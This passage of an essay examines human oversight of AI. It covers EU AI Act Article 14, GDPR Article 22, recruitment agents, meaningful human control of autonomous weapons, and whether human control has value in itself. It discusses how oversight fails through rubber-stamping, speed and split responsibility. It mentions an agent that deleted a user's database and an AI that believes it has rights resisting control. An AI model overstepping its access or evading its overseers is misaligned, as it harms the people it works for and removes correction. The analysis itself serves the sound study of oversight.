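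| Interpreting scores | List what raised or lowered each score | Judge what the score means for the job |
| Overriding | Score every CV again and hold doubtful rejections | Reverse any rejection |
| Stopping | Pause the agent when results look odd | Stop it, whether or not the AI sees a problem |

The second model could check all 1,800 rejections while the recruiter looked at alarms and a random sample, which would leave her little to do on most days. But the company could not assign the oversight to the model alone, however accurate it was, because Article 26(2) requires oversight by natural persons.

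If the agent emails all 1,800 applicants within a minute, the recruiter can technically still reverse a rejection, but a good candidate may have accepted another job by the time the recruiter finds the mistake. The company could hold the emails for two days, much as Railway now delays deletions. Applicants would hardly notice the delay, and the recruiter would have a realistic chance to intervene before the emails go out.

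### When the human step is only a formality

For now, an applicant in the EU must rely on an older law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's preamble gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* explains that the Court of Justice of the European Union treats this as a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if nobody invokes the right.

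Exceptions apply to decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. A company that relies on the contract or consent exception must still let the person obtain human intervention, state her point of view and contest the decision. Article 14 of the AI Act, by contrast, gives the applicant no right to demand that someone reconsider her case.

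Article 22 covers only decisions that are "solely" automated, so an employer could try to escape it by paying someone to click "confirm" 1,800 times. European data-protection authorities advised in 2018 that this would not work, because human involvement must be more than a "token gesture" and come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. The AI Act avoids creating this incentive, because adding a person doesn't change a system's high-risk status.

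The CJEU dealt with a related problem in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender had refused a loan to a woman, whom the Court calls OQ, after SCHUFA reported unfavourably on her. When she asked how it had calculated her score, SCHUFA described its methods in broad terms but kept the factors and their weights secret, according to Cloisters' *CJEU’s first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*. Hesse's data-protection authority declined to act, and she went to court.

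SCHUFA argued that it only produced scores and that the lender made the decisions. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. It relied on the German court's finding that a low score led "in almost all cases" to a refusal, and Verfassungsblog (2023) stresses how much of the reasoning depends on this fact. The judges were also concerned about a gap in protection. According to TLT's *SCHUFA case CJEU rules on scope of Article 22*, SCHUFA would otherwise not have had to explain its scoring, and the bank could not have explained it because it lacked the information.

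The same reasoning probably applies to a firm that sells scores for job applicants, if employers reject nearly everyone with a low score. It may also apply to the recruiter who signs off on the agent's rejections. Reviewing 1,800 applications at three minutes each would take her 90 hours, so she may be tempted to spend ten seconds on each and finish in five hours. In that time she would be unlikely to do much more than read each score.

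But as with Claude Code's permission prompts, a high rate of agreement doesn't prove that the human check is a formality, because the scores may be accurate. The Court did not need a better test to protect OQ, but an employer who wants to show that its recruiter really decides would be wise to plant some wrong scores and see whether she corrects them.

### Preventing harm, protecting rights and keeping someone accountable

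The stated aim of Article 14 is to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. For preventing harm, the overseer matters only for the mistakes she prevents. If a second model found more of the wrongly rejected applicants than the recruiter did, and she added nothing to what it found, harm prevention alone would favour using the model.

Article 22 protects more than accuracy. Suppose the agent marks down an applicant for a two-year gap in her CV, and she wants to explain that she was caring for her father. An AI could read her explanation and raise her score, but Article 22 entitles her to human intervention. The practical argument for this is that a person may recognise a circumstance the system's designers never considered. It is a separate, philosophical question whether she also has a moral right to a human decision, even if an AI would treat her just as well.

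Accountability requires a person or organisation that could have acted differently and has to explain why it didn't. Under the AI Act, the legal duties and fines fall on providers and deployers, so the overseer is not meant to take the blame in their place. Her authority to stop the agent still matters, because the company can't claim afterwards that nobody could have stopped it. But one manager who chose the agent, set its limits and answers for the results may provide more accountability than ten recruiters approving rejections.

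These reasons can support different arrangements in the same company, such as a second model to find errors, a recruiter to hear applicants who object, and a director to answer for the whole process. Hiring one person to click "confirm" 1,800 times would serve none of these purposes well.

### Green's criticism

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, argues that rules requiring human oversight can make matters worse by legitimising flawed systems. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 such policies and concluded from the available evidence that people cannot do what the policies expect of them. Under such a policy, an agency can buy a tool it should have rejected because it is assured that someone will correct the tool's mistakes. If that person fails to, both the agency and the seller can blame her.

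Amazon abandoned an experimental recruitment tool after finding that it marked down CVs that mentioned women's activities (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026, *Regulating AI Agents*). If Amazon had kept the tool and asked recruiters to override unfair scores, a recruiter who saw one CV at a time could easily have missed the pattern, since any single low score might have had a good explanation. The human check would then have made a discriminatory tool look acceptable.

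Green proposes to move the main safeguard from the individual overseer to the institution. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would have a chance to review and approve these justifications through a democratic process before the agency adopted the algorithm.

The AI Act doesn't rely on human oversight alone. Providers must also manage risks and check their data for bias, and Article 14 directs oversight particularly at the risks that remain. Some deployers, mainly public bodies and private providers of public services, must assess how a high-risk system would affect fundamental rights before they use it. This partly matches Green's proposal. But as Gardhouse and colleagues point out, providers mostly judge for themselves whether they comply, and the duty to assess effects on rights doesn't extend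 to private employers' management systems. Under these rules, the company with 2,000 applicants wouldn't need anyone's approval.

Another reply accepts his evidence but proposes testing overseers before relying on them. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes possible methods ranging from simple checklists to experiments on whether the oversight works. A checklist could confirm that the system has a stop button and that the recruiter attended a course, but only an experiment could show whether she would notice a problem.

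Such an experiment would be fairly easy to design. The company could give a recruiter 200 of the agent's rejections, including 20 known mistakes. If she reversed 12 of the 20, her miss rate would be 40 per cent, and if she also reversed 9 of the 180 correct rejections, her false-alarm rate would be 5 per cent. These estimates would be rough. With only 20 mistakes in the test, her true rate of catching them could plausibly be from about 40 to 80 per cent. The company could get a better estimate by testing several recruiters, and it should have them work at their normal speed.

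Article 14 requires that people can oversee a system "effectively" but sets no numerical standard, so someone would still have to decide whether a 40 per cent miss rate was good enough. It would make sense to compare the oversight with the alternatives, including a second model, a recruiter working without any AI, and not using the agent. If the oversight proved inadequate, Green's argument would apply in full, and the company ought to change the system rather than give the recruiter more training.

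*The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the Act depends on human oversight and that there is no evidence such oversight works. That is too sweeping, given the results of Buçinca and her colleagues, but it is a fair complaint about any system whose overseers nobody has tested.

### Agents that act faster than people can follow

Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that Article 14 suits AI agents, even when the overseer is competent. They point out that agents can work at superhuman speed and start other agents, and that people understand little of how agents reach decisions. In their view, the abilities listed in Article 14 depend on a person being able to understand an agent's behaviour in real time, and on it being technically possible to halt or reverse the agent's actions.

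They give two reasons for doubting the second point. Someone must specify in advance which events should trigger an automatic kill switch, which is difficult if the agent keeps meeting new situations. Undoing an agent's work requires a safe earlier state to return to, and some actions leave none. For example, an agent managing a whole recruitment process could choose its own tools to check applicants' credentials. If it sent their details to an unsuitable website, the recruiter could stop it from sending more but could not get those details back.

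Providers may also lack information they need. A company that builds a recruitment agent on another company's model must explain the agent's limits to its customers, but Gardhouse and colleagues argue that model developers don't have to disclose enough to make that possible.

Their criticism of the deployer's duties is less convincing. They read the Act as requiring providers to specify oversight measures without requiring deployers to implement them. Yet deployers must follow the provider's instructions, and Article 26(3) refers to their freedom to organise resources "for the purpose of implementing the human oversight measures indicated by the provider", which seems to assume that deployers will implement those measures. The wording could be clearer, and a company that wanted to do very little might exploit it.

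The rule isn't necessarily wrong just because some agents can't meet it. If nobody can effectively oversee a recruitment agent, Article 14 most naturally means that its provider must redesign it before selling it in the EU. The agent can score CVs at full speed, as long as it waits for human approval before rejecting people or sending their data elsewhere. Gardhouse and colleagues acknowledge that oversight is sometimes possible but warn that it can be expensive and remove much of the benefit of autonomy. Those drawbacks seem acceptable in hiring, but they would be much harder to accept in a system that has to respond to a cyberattack within seconds.

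The 2026 Singapore Consensus offers a way to combine human checkpoints with supervision by AI. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to it, including Jaan Tallinn and staff of leading AI companies. Its main part sets priorities for safety research, and a companion report covers managing AI agents. The contributors accept that people can't approve every action in a long task. They recommend that people make decisions at defined points, chosen according to an action's risk, sensitivity and reversibility. Between those points, deployers can combine live monitoring, batch review and AI-assisted oversight.

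The Singapore government's framework for agents, which the companion report cites, is more specific about what needs human approval. It lists high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and anything beyond limits the user has set. Our hypothetical employer could let the agent score CVs and arrange interviews unattended, but have a recruiter approve each batch of rejections and any new tool that would receive applicants' data.

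This is compatible with Article 14, provided a competent person can still override and stop the agent between checkpoints. The contributors still treat supervision by AI as an unsolved problem. They list ways of verifying AI supervisors among their research priorities, and warn that people may struggle to understand oversight that developers have largely handed to AI.

They also suggest relaxing approval requirements as an agent proves reliable. This makes sense, but reliability takes a long time to establish. If a recruiter checks 300 randomly chosen rejections and correctly finds no mistakes, the agent's error rate could still be as high as about 1 per cent, which would mean 18 wrongly rejected people among 1,800. If the provider then replaces the model, the recruiter has to start again.

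## Human control over autonomous weapons

Killing someone is irreversible, but the AI Act's oversight rules do not cover weapons because the Act exempts systems used only for military purposes. The laws of war apply to every weapon, but they do not specifically prohibit autonomous ones, as Devitt points out in *Meaningful Human Command* (2023). States have argued for more than a decade about whether to add a rule requiring human control.

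The US Department of Defense defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Engaging a target means attacking it. A weapon can therefore count as autonomous with a human on the loop, but not with a human in the loop.

### Where the phrase came from

Article 36, a British campaign group, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in a 2013 report on autonomy in the UK's weapons. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) reports that it was a central theme of United Nations talks by 2014. Article 36 holds that people, rather than computers, should control decisions about lethal force and so remain morally responsible for them.

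The word "meaningful" in "meaningful human control" is meant to exclude arrangements that keep a person in the loop without any real say, such as an operator who pushes a button by reflex whenever a light comes on. But it doesn't specify how much say is enough, and the US government has criticised the phrase as subjective and ambiguous. Its vagueness probably also helped it spread, since states could endorse it without agreeing on what they would have to give up.

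The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single state can block a decision. Before the review conference in Geneva in November 2026, the International Committee of the Red Cross called for binding rules within a year. The United States instead proposed five years of discussion about optional guidelines, according to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026). Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report, according to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026).

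On 21 November, negotiators announced a compromise under which states will "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". A group of government experts is to report in 2028. Stanciuc (2026), in *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'*, notes that the decision does not mention a legally binding instrument, so whatever the states draft could be optional.

A supplier can also try to set limits by contract. Anthropic sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026) reports that the government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation two to one in September 2026. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that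 this ruling still stood in mid-November, although a California court had found a parallel designation unconstitutional.

### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the Delft University of Technology philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven tried to define "meaningful human control" precisely. They started from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory that a person is responsible for an action if the process behind it responds to reasons and is the person's own. Someone with agoraphobia may see that a stranger in the street needs help and still be unable to go out, because the phobia stops his behaviour from responding to that reason. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a weapon, its software and the people who run it as one such process, and set two conditions for it.

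The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. A system meets it if it would have acted differently had those reasons or facts been different. One of their examples is a program that seemed to tell wolves from huskies but was detecting snow, which appeared in most of the wolf pictures. Its answers were right, but it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf, so it was not tracking the animals.

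The tracing condition requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system understands both what it can do and that others may rightly hold her responsible for its effects. She need not be present when the harm occurs. A drunk driver may be unable to decide sensibly by the time he crashes, but we trace his responsibility back to his decision to drink before driving.

Suppose software proposes 180 targets an hour to one operator, who has 20 seconds for each. He sees a satellite image, a label and a confidence score, and clicks to approve or reject. One proposed target is a warehouse where the enemy has stored rockets. The image is three weeks old, so it doesn't show the forty families who moved in last week to shelter from the fighting. Because the operator approves each attack, the system is not an autonomous weapon under the American definition, and a treaty that banned only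 autonomous weapons might not cover it.

The operator's commander does not want to kill these families. But their arrival changes nothing on the operator's screen, so he will almost certainly approve the attack, as he would have before they came. The system therefore fails the tracking condition. It also fails at the next warehouse, which contains only rockets, because the operator's approval there is right only by luck. He can make the system respond to what he sees in the picture in 20 seconds, such as a playground in one labelled "barracks", at least until approval fatigue sets in, but not to anything the picture leaves out.

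The tracing condition fails in a less obvious way. The engineers know how old the images are but assume that the commander checks. The commander accepts responsibility for every attack but believes that the software gets new images daily. The operator expects blame for any mistake he makes, but nobody has told him how old the images are either. The condition requires the same person to have both the knowledge and the sense of responsibility, but here the engineers have the first and the commander and operator have the second. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe this kind of split between programmers and commanders as a gap in responsibility.

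This second failure is easier to repair. If someone tells the commander about the images and she keeps the same pace anyway, the deaths trace back to her, as the crash does to the driver. But the families would be safer only with newer images, fewer proposals per hour, or a rule that confines the software to places without civilians, such as the open sea.

It would be unfair to put much of the blame on the operator. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, propose that a person's responsibility should match both their authority and their ability to control the system. The operator has the authority to reject any target but very little ability to tell which ones he should reject.

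### Whether the machine would make fewer mistakes

None of this shows that a person should make the decision to kill. The three main arguments that one should are based on accuracy, responsibility and dignity. Imagining a weapon that makes fewer mistakes than soldiers do helps to separate them.

The laws of war require attackers to distinguish combatants from civilians, to avoid civilian harm that is excessive relative to the military advantage they expect, and to use force only where necessary. Critics of autonomous weapons argue that machines can't make these judgements well enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agreed that this was true of robots in 2018. A machine may recognise a rifle, for example, without being able to tell a fighter from a farmer guarding his sheep.

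The argument from accuracy depends on the state of technology. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued since 2009 that machines could eventually follow the laws of war better than soldiers, who are frightened, exhausted and sometimes vengeful. If he is right, accuracy becomes a reason to let the machines decide. Suppose soldiers wrongly hit civilians in 5 of every 100 attacks and machines do so in 2. Anyone who insists on a human decision then has to justify 3 more wrongful attacks in every 100.

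A cheap and accurate weapon may encourage an army to attack more often, and 400 attacks with an error rate of 2 per cent would wrongly hit civilians 8 times, compared with 5 times in 100 attacks by soldiers. That is a good reason to limit the number of attacks, but it doesn't show that people should choose the targets.

The other complication is that some judgements cannot be checked against a known answer. An investigator can establish whether a building was a school, but cannot establish in the same way whether destroying a bridge was worth three civilian lives. International courts ask what a "reasonable military commander" would have decided. Researchers could still compare a machine's decisions on past cases with those of a panel of experienced commanders, and the machine might agree with the panel more often than a tired officer does. The accuracy argument for human control would therefore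 fail if a machine did better than people on both kinds of judgement.

### Responsibility gaps

A responsibility gap arises when a machine causes terrible harm and nobody meets the conditions for responsibility. The programmer could not foresee the attack, the commander could not control it, and punishing the machine would be pointless. Christof Heyns, a human-rights lawyer who reported to the UN on unlawful killings, called this an "accountability vacuum". Georgia Hinds, a Red Cross legal adviser, told NPR that "you cannot hold a machine accountable for a violation of the law", and that the commander remains accountable.

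A gap in responsibility can remain even if the commander is accountable in law, because criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge and intention. A commander who deployed a well-tested weapon in good faith may have had neither. Convicting her anyway would be unfair, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add that courts might find such charges hard to uphold.

The argument still applies to a very accurate machine, because it will sometimes kill the wrong people, and their families will still want someone to answer for it. But the argument loses some force as errors become rarer. It would be strange to accept several extra deaths so that someone can be blamed for each one. Soldiers also make honest mistakes for which nobody is guilty.

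The best reply is that a person can be answerable without having chosen the target. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, call this strict moral answerability. An answerable person owes the people affected an explanation and a justification, and the answerability is "strict" because it does not depend on fault. They distinguish the chance to prevent a particular harm as it happens from the earlier chance to take precautions against harms of that kind. A commander may have been unable to stop the attack that killed a family, but she could test the weapon beforehand, limit where it operated and decide whether to use it. She therefore owes the family an explanation and a justification even if she did everything right.

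This would give the family an explanation, but not a conviction or compensation, which Baum and colleagues treat as separate questions. It also works only if the commander accepts the weapon's acts as her own, and relying on computers may weaken people's sense of responsibility. Still, the reply seems largely successful. The argument from responsibility requires an identifiable person who decides to use the weapon and answers for what it does, but that person need not approve every attack.

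### Dignity

Hinds made a different objection when she said that letting an algorithm decide who dies is not a problem "you can fix with better technology". Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology, developed a version of it in *On banning autonomous weapon systems* (2012). He argues that killing is arbitrary unless a person has considered whether it is justified. A machine can apply a rule about whom to attack, but it does not understand what a life is worth or what it means to end one. Heyns argued similarly that an autonomous weapon reduces people to data for processing and leaves them nobody to appeal to.

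This argument would hold even if the machine never made a mistake. It also applies to enemy soldiers, whom the accuracy argument largely ignores because killing them is often lawful. A sniper who could lawfully shoot a soldier washing his socks in a stream may decide not to. An army could program a weapon to spare people who are washing, but the soldier would then owe his life to a general policy rather than to someone who saw him and chose to spare him. The argument is about what we owe the people a weapon might kill, so it is narrower than Sven Nyholm's argument about whether control over AI has value in itself.

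The most serious objection to the dignity argument is that much ordinary warfare also kills people without considering them as individuals. A gunner who fires a shell at map coordinates 20 kilometres away never considers the people it will kill, and they can't appeal to him either. If killing without individual consideration is wrong, then artillery and most bombing are wrong too. A defender of the argument could accept that conclusion, or reply that the gunner at least knows he is killing people and has to live with it. Individual consideration also doesn't guarantee dignity, since someone who sees and hates his victim has considered him as an individual but hardly treats him with more dignity than the gunner does.

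Civilians might also reject this protection. If a village could choose between attackers who deliberate about each target and hit civilians 5 times in 100, and a machine that hits them 2 times in 100, most of the villagers would probably prefer the machine. It is hard to tell them that their dignity requires the higher risk. In my hypothetical warehouse case, accuracy and deliberation don't conflict, because an approver who looks at an old photograph for 20 seconds gives the families neither. Asaro requires that whoever decides has time to deliberate, suitable training and good information. By his standard, adding a hurried approver does almost nothing for civilians.

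The dignity argument is therefore the only one of the three that directly supports requiring a human decision for every killing. But it depends on a moral premise that many people don't share, and under it the person deciding would have to do far more than click to approve it.

### Deciding in advance

Asaro believes that a person must decide to launch each attack shortly before it happens. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss Roorda's view that it can be enough for commanders to plan the operation properly under procedures like NATO's, and then release a weapon that chooses its targets within the plan. They agree that control need not be exercised at the last moment, but doubt that commanders currently understand these weapons well enough. Before releasing one, a general would have to judge whether it could obey the law in that place, whether her staff could switch it off immediately,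 whether the enemy could take it over, and how well trained its operators were.

Devitt proposes a way to do this thinking beforehand, modeled on the advance care directive, in which a patient records which treatments she would refuse if she became unable to decide. In an advance control directive, a commander would record what an autonomous system may do while it is out of contact or acting too fast for anyone to intervene. The commander would first work through scenarios with lawyers, engineers and other experts in a simulation, slowing down a system that acts in milliseconds and speeding up one that patrols the ocean for months so that people could follow both. The directive would then set out the permitted missions and conditions, the commander's goals and attitude to risk, who is responsible for which functions, and what records the system must keep.

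In the warehouse case, a directive might forbid attacks on any building without an image from the past 24 hours. Software could apply that rule consistently to all 180 proposals. If it held back 150 of them, including the warehouse, the operator would have two minutes for each of the remaining 30. The rule would not save families who had arrived six hours earlier, after an image recent enough to satisfy it. But it would make the system account for the image's age, which the operator had no way of noticing.

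Devitt acknowledges that the medical model has a poor record. There is plenty of evidence that advance care directives fail to improve the outcomes that matter, because patients' conditions change in ways nobody planned for. She suggests that machines may be easier to direct, since their functions can be limited and they won't depart from what the commander authorised. This is only partly reassuring, because a doctor who sees that a directive doesn't fit the situation can hesitate, whereas a weapon may carry out an outdated instruction exactly. A commander also makes decisions about other people without their consent, while a patient makes them about her own body.

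Devitt argues that if a weapon is justified, it ought to have such a directive, so that others can examine the justification. She does not argue that any particular weapon is justified. Her less controversial examples include robots that search tunnels for trapped miners.

Baum and colleagues develop a similar idea for AI agents in general, which they call anticipatory oversight. The person in charge writes a "normative agenda" that sets out the agent's purposes, the limits of its authority, the values it should weigh, and when it must hand a decision back to a person. She then inspects what the agent did and revises the agenda. Their example is an agent that handles email and appointments for the head of a research group. Each meeting it declines is reasonable to decline, but after a week she finds that most of them were with students who needed supervision. Checking the decisions one at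 a time would not have revealed this, and she may not have known how much she cared about supervising students until she saw the pattern.

Military operations could produce similar patterns. Each attack on a pumping station might look proportionate, while a week of them leaves a city without water. Regular inspection could reveal the pattern, but improving an agenda through its failures is much more acceptable for appointments than for attacks. Baum and colleagues do allow for testing in simulation first, and say people should postpone using a high-risk agent until they can supervise it properly. They also warn that agendas and inspection records can create an illusion of control. A signed directive that nobody has tested would be an example.

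### Whose reasons the weapon follows

When control is exercised in advance, it also matters more whose reasons the system is supposed to track. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require only that the reasons be human and relevant. They accept the uncomfortable consequence that a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack has meaningful human control over it, because the weapon does what she wants. She is clearly culpable, which is the point of the concept, but her control does not help her victims.

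One could require the system to track good reasons instead of whatever its user happens to want. Veluwenkamp (2022) favours something like this in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, but Baum and colleagues explain that it leads to a further difficulty, which Veluwenkamp himself raises. The wrongness of killing children is a reason for the commander to hold fire, but it is equally a reason for her enemy and everyone else. A weapon that responds to this reason behaves well, but that doesn't show that it is under her control rather than anyone else's, and so doesn't show who should answer for what it does.

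Baum and colleagues reply that people have many of their reasons because of their roles. The head of the research group must protect her students' time because she is their supervisor, so an agent that follows her agenda is tracking her reasons in particular. This reply works well for an office agent with one user. In an army, however, the commander has a duty to complete the mission, the legal adviser has a duty to prevent unlawful attacks, and both may contribute to the same directive. Baum and colleagues leave arrangements with several people in charge for later work, so the question is not yet settled for weapons.

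### The strike on the school in Minab

These questions arose in the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system from the software company Palantir, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike during the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab.

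A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds. We cannot infer from this how long anyone had to consider the school, because many people may have worked at the same time and may have prepared some targets long before.

Press reports citing US officials blame the strike on outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*, 2026).

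These statements could all be true. Software that works as designed can pass on an outdated description of a building, and people can rely on the software too much. If a human made the final decision, someone was in the loop, but that person may have had no way to recognise a school.

The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. It is not publicly known whether an AI system proposed the school as a target, whether Claude processed any information about it, what the person who approved the strike saw, how long they had to decide, or who received the warnings. If the warnings never reached anyone who could stop the strike, the failure may resemble the one in the warehouse case. If an officer with that authority read them and went ahead, that officer knew enough to be held responsible for the deaths, regardless of the software's role.

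## Whether human control is valuable in itself

Suppose a town council uses AI agents to pay its suppliers, schedule road repairs and allocate council flats. A team of officials used to supervise the agents, but an AI supervisor has gradually taken over. It approves, watches and reviews the agents' actions, stops them when necessary and repairs any damage. It does at least as well as the officials did on every outcome, and no group of residents is worse off. The last official is about to retire, and the council has to decide whether to replace her.

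If her work mattered only for its results, the council can leave her post empty. Human control would then have only instrumental value, meaning that it is valuable only for what it brings about. But some people would feel that the town loses something when she leaves, even if the roads and the flats are better managed without her. They think human control is also valuable in itself. Most people value friendship in this way, and wouldn't swap a friend for a service that offered equally good advice and help.

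No real AI supervisor has such a record, but if we imagine one that does, we already know who supervises better, and the only question left is who should supervise.

### Whether safety or responsibility explains the loss

The feeling that something is missing is weak evidence that human control is valuable in itself, because people can't easily set aside what they know about real machines. Someone who dislikes the empty office may be worrying that the AI supervisor will one day fail in a way nobody has seen before. This worry is sensible, but it is about safety, and more good results should reduce it. If another fifty years of them wouldn't change how she feels, she probably has some other reason for disliking the empty office.

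Her reason might be that a person should be responsible, since a family that has waited six years for a flat deserves an explanation from someone. But the councillors who chose the AI supervisor and set its limits can give that explanation, just as a commander can answer for a weapon's attacks without having picked each target.

Public arguments for human control mostly appeal to safety. A recent example is Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* (2026), a draft set of rules that will guide development of the company's own models from 2027 (Revell, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, 2026). According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, so a model has to fail at a task rather than work around the rules.

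Microsoft's stated reasons for that ranking are instrumental, although the ranking could also suggest that it values control for its own sake. In the draft, Microsoft expects superintelligent systems to surpass people at most tasks within a decade, and it calls controlling them "one of the greatest challenges humanity has ever faced", as quoted in MediaPost's *Microsoft Releases AI Code Of Conduct Draft* (2026). *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code* (Gibson, 2026) describes a core philosophy that puts people first. Putting people first determines whose interests the models should serve, but a council could also serve its residents' interests through an AI supervisor.

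Someone who cares only about safety can still have good reason to want a strict ranking. If a model could set human control aside whenever it judged this to be safe, people would be relying on judgement they can't yet trust. But this reason weakens as the model's judgement proves reliable. In the imaginary town that has already happened, so the safety case for Microsoft's ranking would give the council no reason to replace its last official.

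### Nyholm's argument from self-control

In *A new control problem?* (2022), the philosopher Sven Nyholm gives an argument for human control that doesn't depend on safety. He first divides control into five dimensions, and a person can have more or less of each. The table applies these dimensions to the council after the last official has left.

| Dimension of control | What the council still has |
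|---|---|
| The system follows one's values, wishes or instructions | As much as before, or more |
| One understands the system | Less, because nobody works with the agents every day |
| One can monitor it | Only what the AI supervisor reports |
| One can intervene and steer it | A little, and only slowly |
| One can change or stop it | All of it, if councillors can still switch the agents off |

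Nyholm adds that control can be direct or indirect. A driver controls a car directly, while a passenger controls it indirectly by telling the chauffeur where to go. Control can also be more or less robust, since a skilled driver keeps it in bad weather and a poor one may not. The council ends up roughly in the passenger's position. It has lost some control but far from all of it, so the official's retirement is a less drastic change than it first seemed. If control has value in itself, we also need to know which of the five dimensions that value depends on.

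In outline, Nyholm's argument runs as follows:

1. Self-control is good in itself, or is part of something that is.
2. Some AI systems extend the agency of the people who use them, so that people act through them.
3. Controlling one's own extended agency is a form of self-control.
4. Controlling such an AI system can therefore be good in itself.

He puts the conclusion cautiously, as something that may hold in certain respects.

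Nyholm draws on several traditions to argue that self-control is good in itself. The Stoics treated it as part of virtue, which they valued as an end. Kant thought it contributed to a person's inner worth. It also seems to be part of personal autonomy, and the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron considers it an aspect of human dignity. Nyholm adds that people admire the gymnast Simone Biles's control over her body for its own sake.

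These examples support only the narrower claim that some kinds of control are valuable. As Nyholm notes, Kant thought self-control unconditionally good only in combination with a good will, and self-control can make a burglar better at burglary. People admire Biles because what she does is extraordinarily difficult. An official who clicks yes on the fortieth prompt of the morning has formal control, but people wouldn't admire it.

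The claim that people act through AI systems is more controversial because an AI agent, unlike a hammer, pursues goals and responds to what it finds. Nyholm suggests that we can regard the agent's goals as our own and its pursuit of them as an extension of ours. He also cites philosophers who argue that some AI systems can become part of their users' thinking. This is plausible when someone understands an agent well and it does what she had in mind, but less so for Crane and the agent that deleted his database. Nyholm compares a person who loses control of an AI system to someone who drinks too much and then loses control of a car. But the drinker knew that drinking was dangerous, and Crane did not know that the token permitted deletions.

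Even if the agents do extend the council's agency, self-control sometimes means giving up control. A woman shows self-control when she hands her car keys to a friend before a party so that she can't drive home drunk. A council that knows its officials stop reading after fifty prompts could likewise show self-control by installing an AI supervisor. Nyholm himself says that people can want too much control.

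But the friend gives the keys back in the morning. If the woman could never get them back, she would have lost control of her car, however sensible the original decision. The argument from self-control therefore gives the council a reason to choose the agents' goals and keep the power to change or stop them, but much less reason to have somebody approve individual actions.

### When the system resembles a person

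Nyholm also argues that control can be bad in itself. It is wrong for one adult to control another completely, so if an AI system were a person, controlling it completely would be wrong too. He doubts that machines will ever have humanlike minds, and worries more about what such control would symbolise. One of his examples is Erica, a robot that Hiroshi Ishiguro made to look like a woman. Even if Erica feels nothing, wanting to control it completely represents an ugly desire to control a woman completely. Yet it might be unsafe not to control such a robot. Nyholm therefore suggests not building humanoid robots without a strong reason, and preferring software that can count as an extension of ourselves.

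That advice was easier to follow in 2022. Today's agents have no faces, but they hold conversations, and Crane's agent apologised to him in the first person. Nyholm's worry covers things that behave like people as well as things that look like them, so it now seems to apply to some ordinary software.

AI companies disagree about how seriously to take the possibility that an AI could be wronged. Anthropic has written that it is unsure whether Claude is a moral patient, meaning a being whose interests count morally. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, objects strongly in *A warning about ‘model welfare’* (2026). He asserts that AIs are not conscious and warns that a system that believes it has rights may be impossible to control. That risk is a reason not to train a model to believe it has rights, but it isn't evidence about whether the model is conscious. If Suleyman is right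 that no AI is conscious, only the symbolic objection remains, and developers could meet much of it by making agents sound less like people.

The two halves of Nyholm's view are hard to apply to the same system, because an agent that is an extension of me isn't somebody else whom I could dominate. The only exception he considers is a robotic copy that Ishiguro made of himself. An AI supervisor with better judgement than any official seems more like a colleague than an extension of the council, so controlling it is unlikely to have the value of self-control and more likely to involve the wrong of controlling another. If controlling it is wrong, putting it in charge of the other agents wouldn't remove that wrong, because the council would still be controlling them all through it.

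### When the system acts for many people

Unlike a woman deciding about her own car keys, the council's agents act for a whole town. Nyholm extends his argument to groups. He suggests that a hospital or police force that keeps its AI systems under control shows a kind of organisational self-control, and that a military unit that loses control of dangerous AI shows the corresponding vice.

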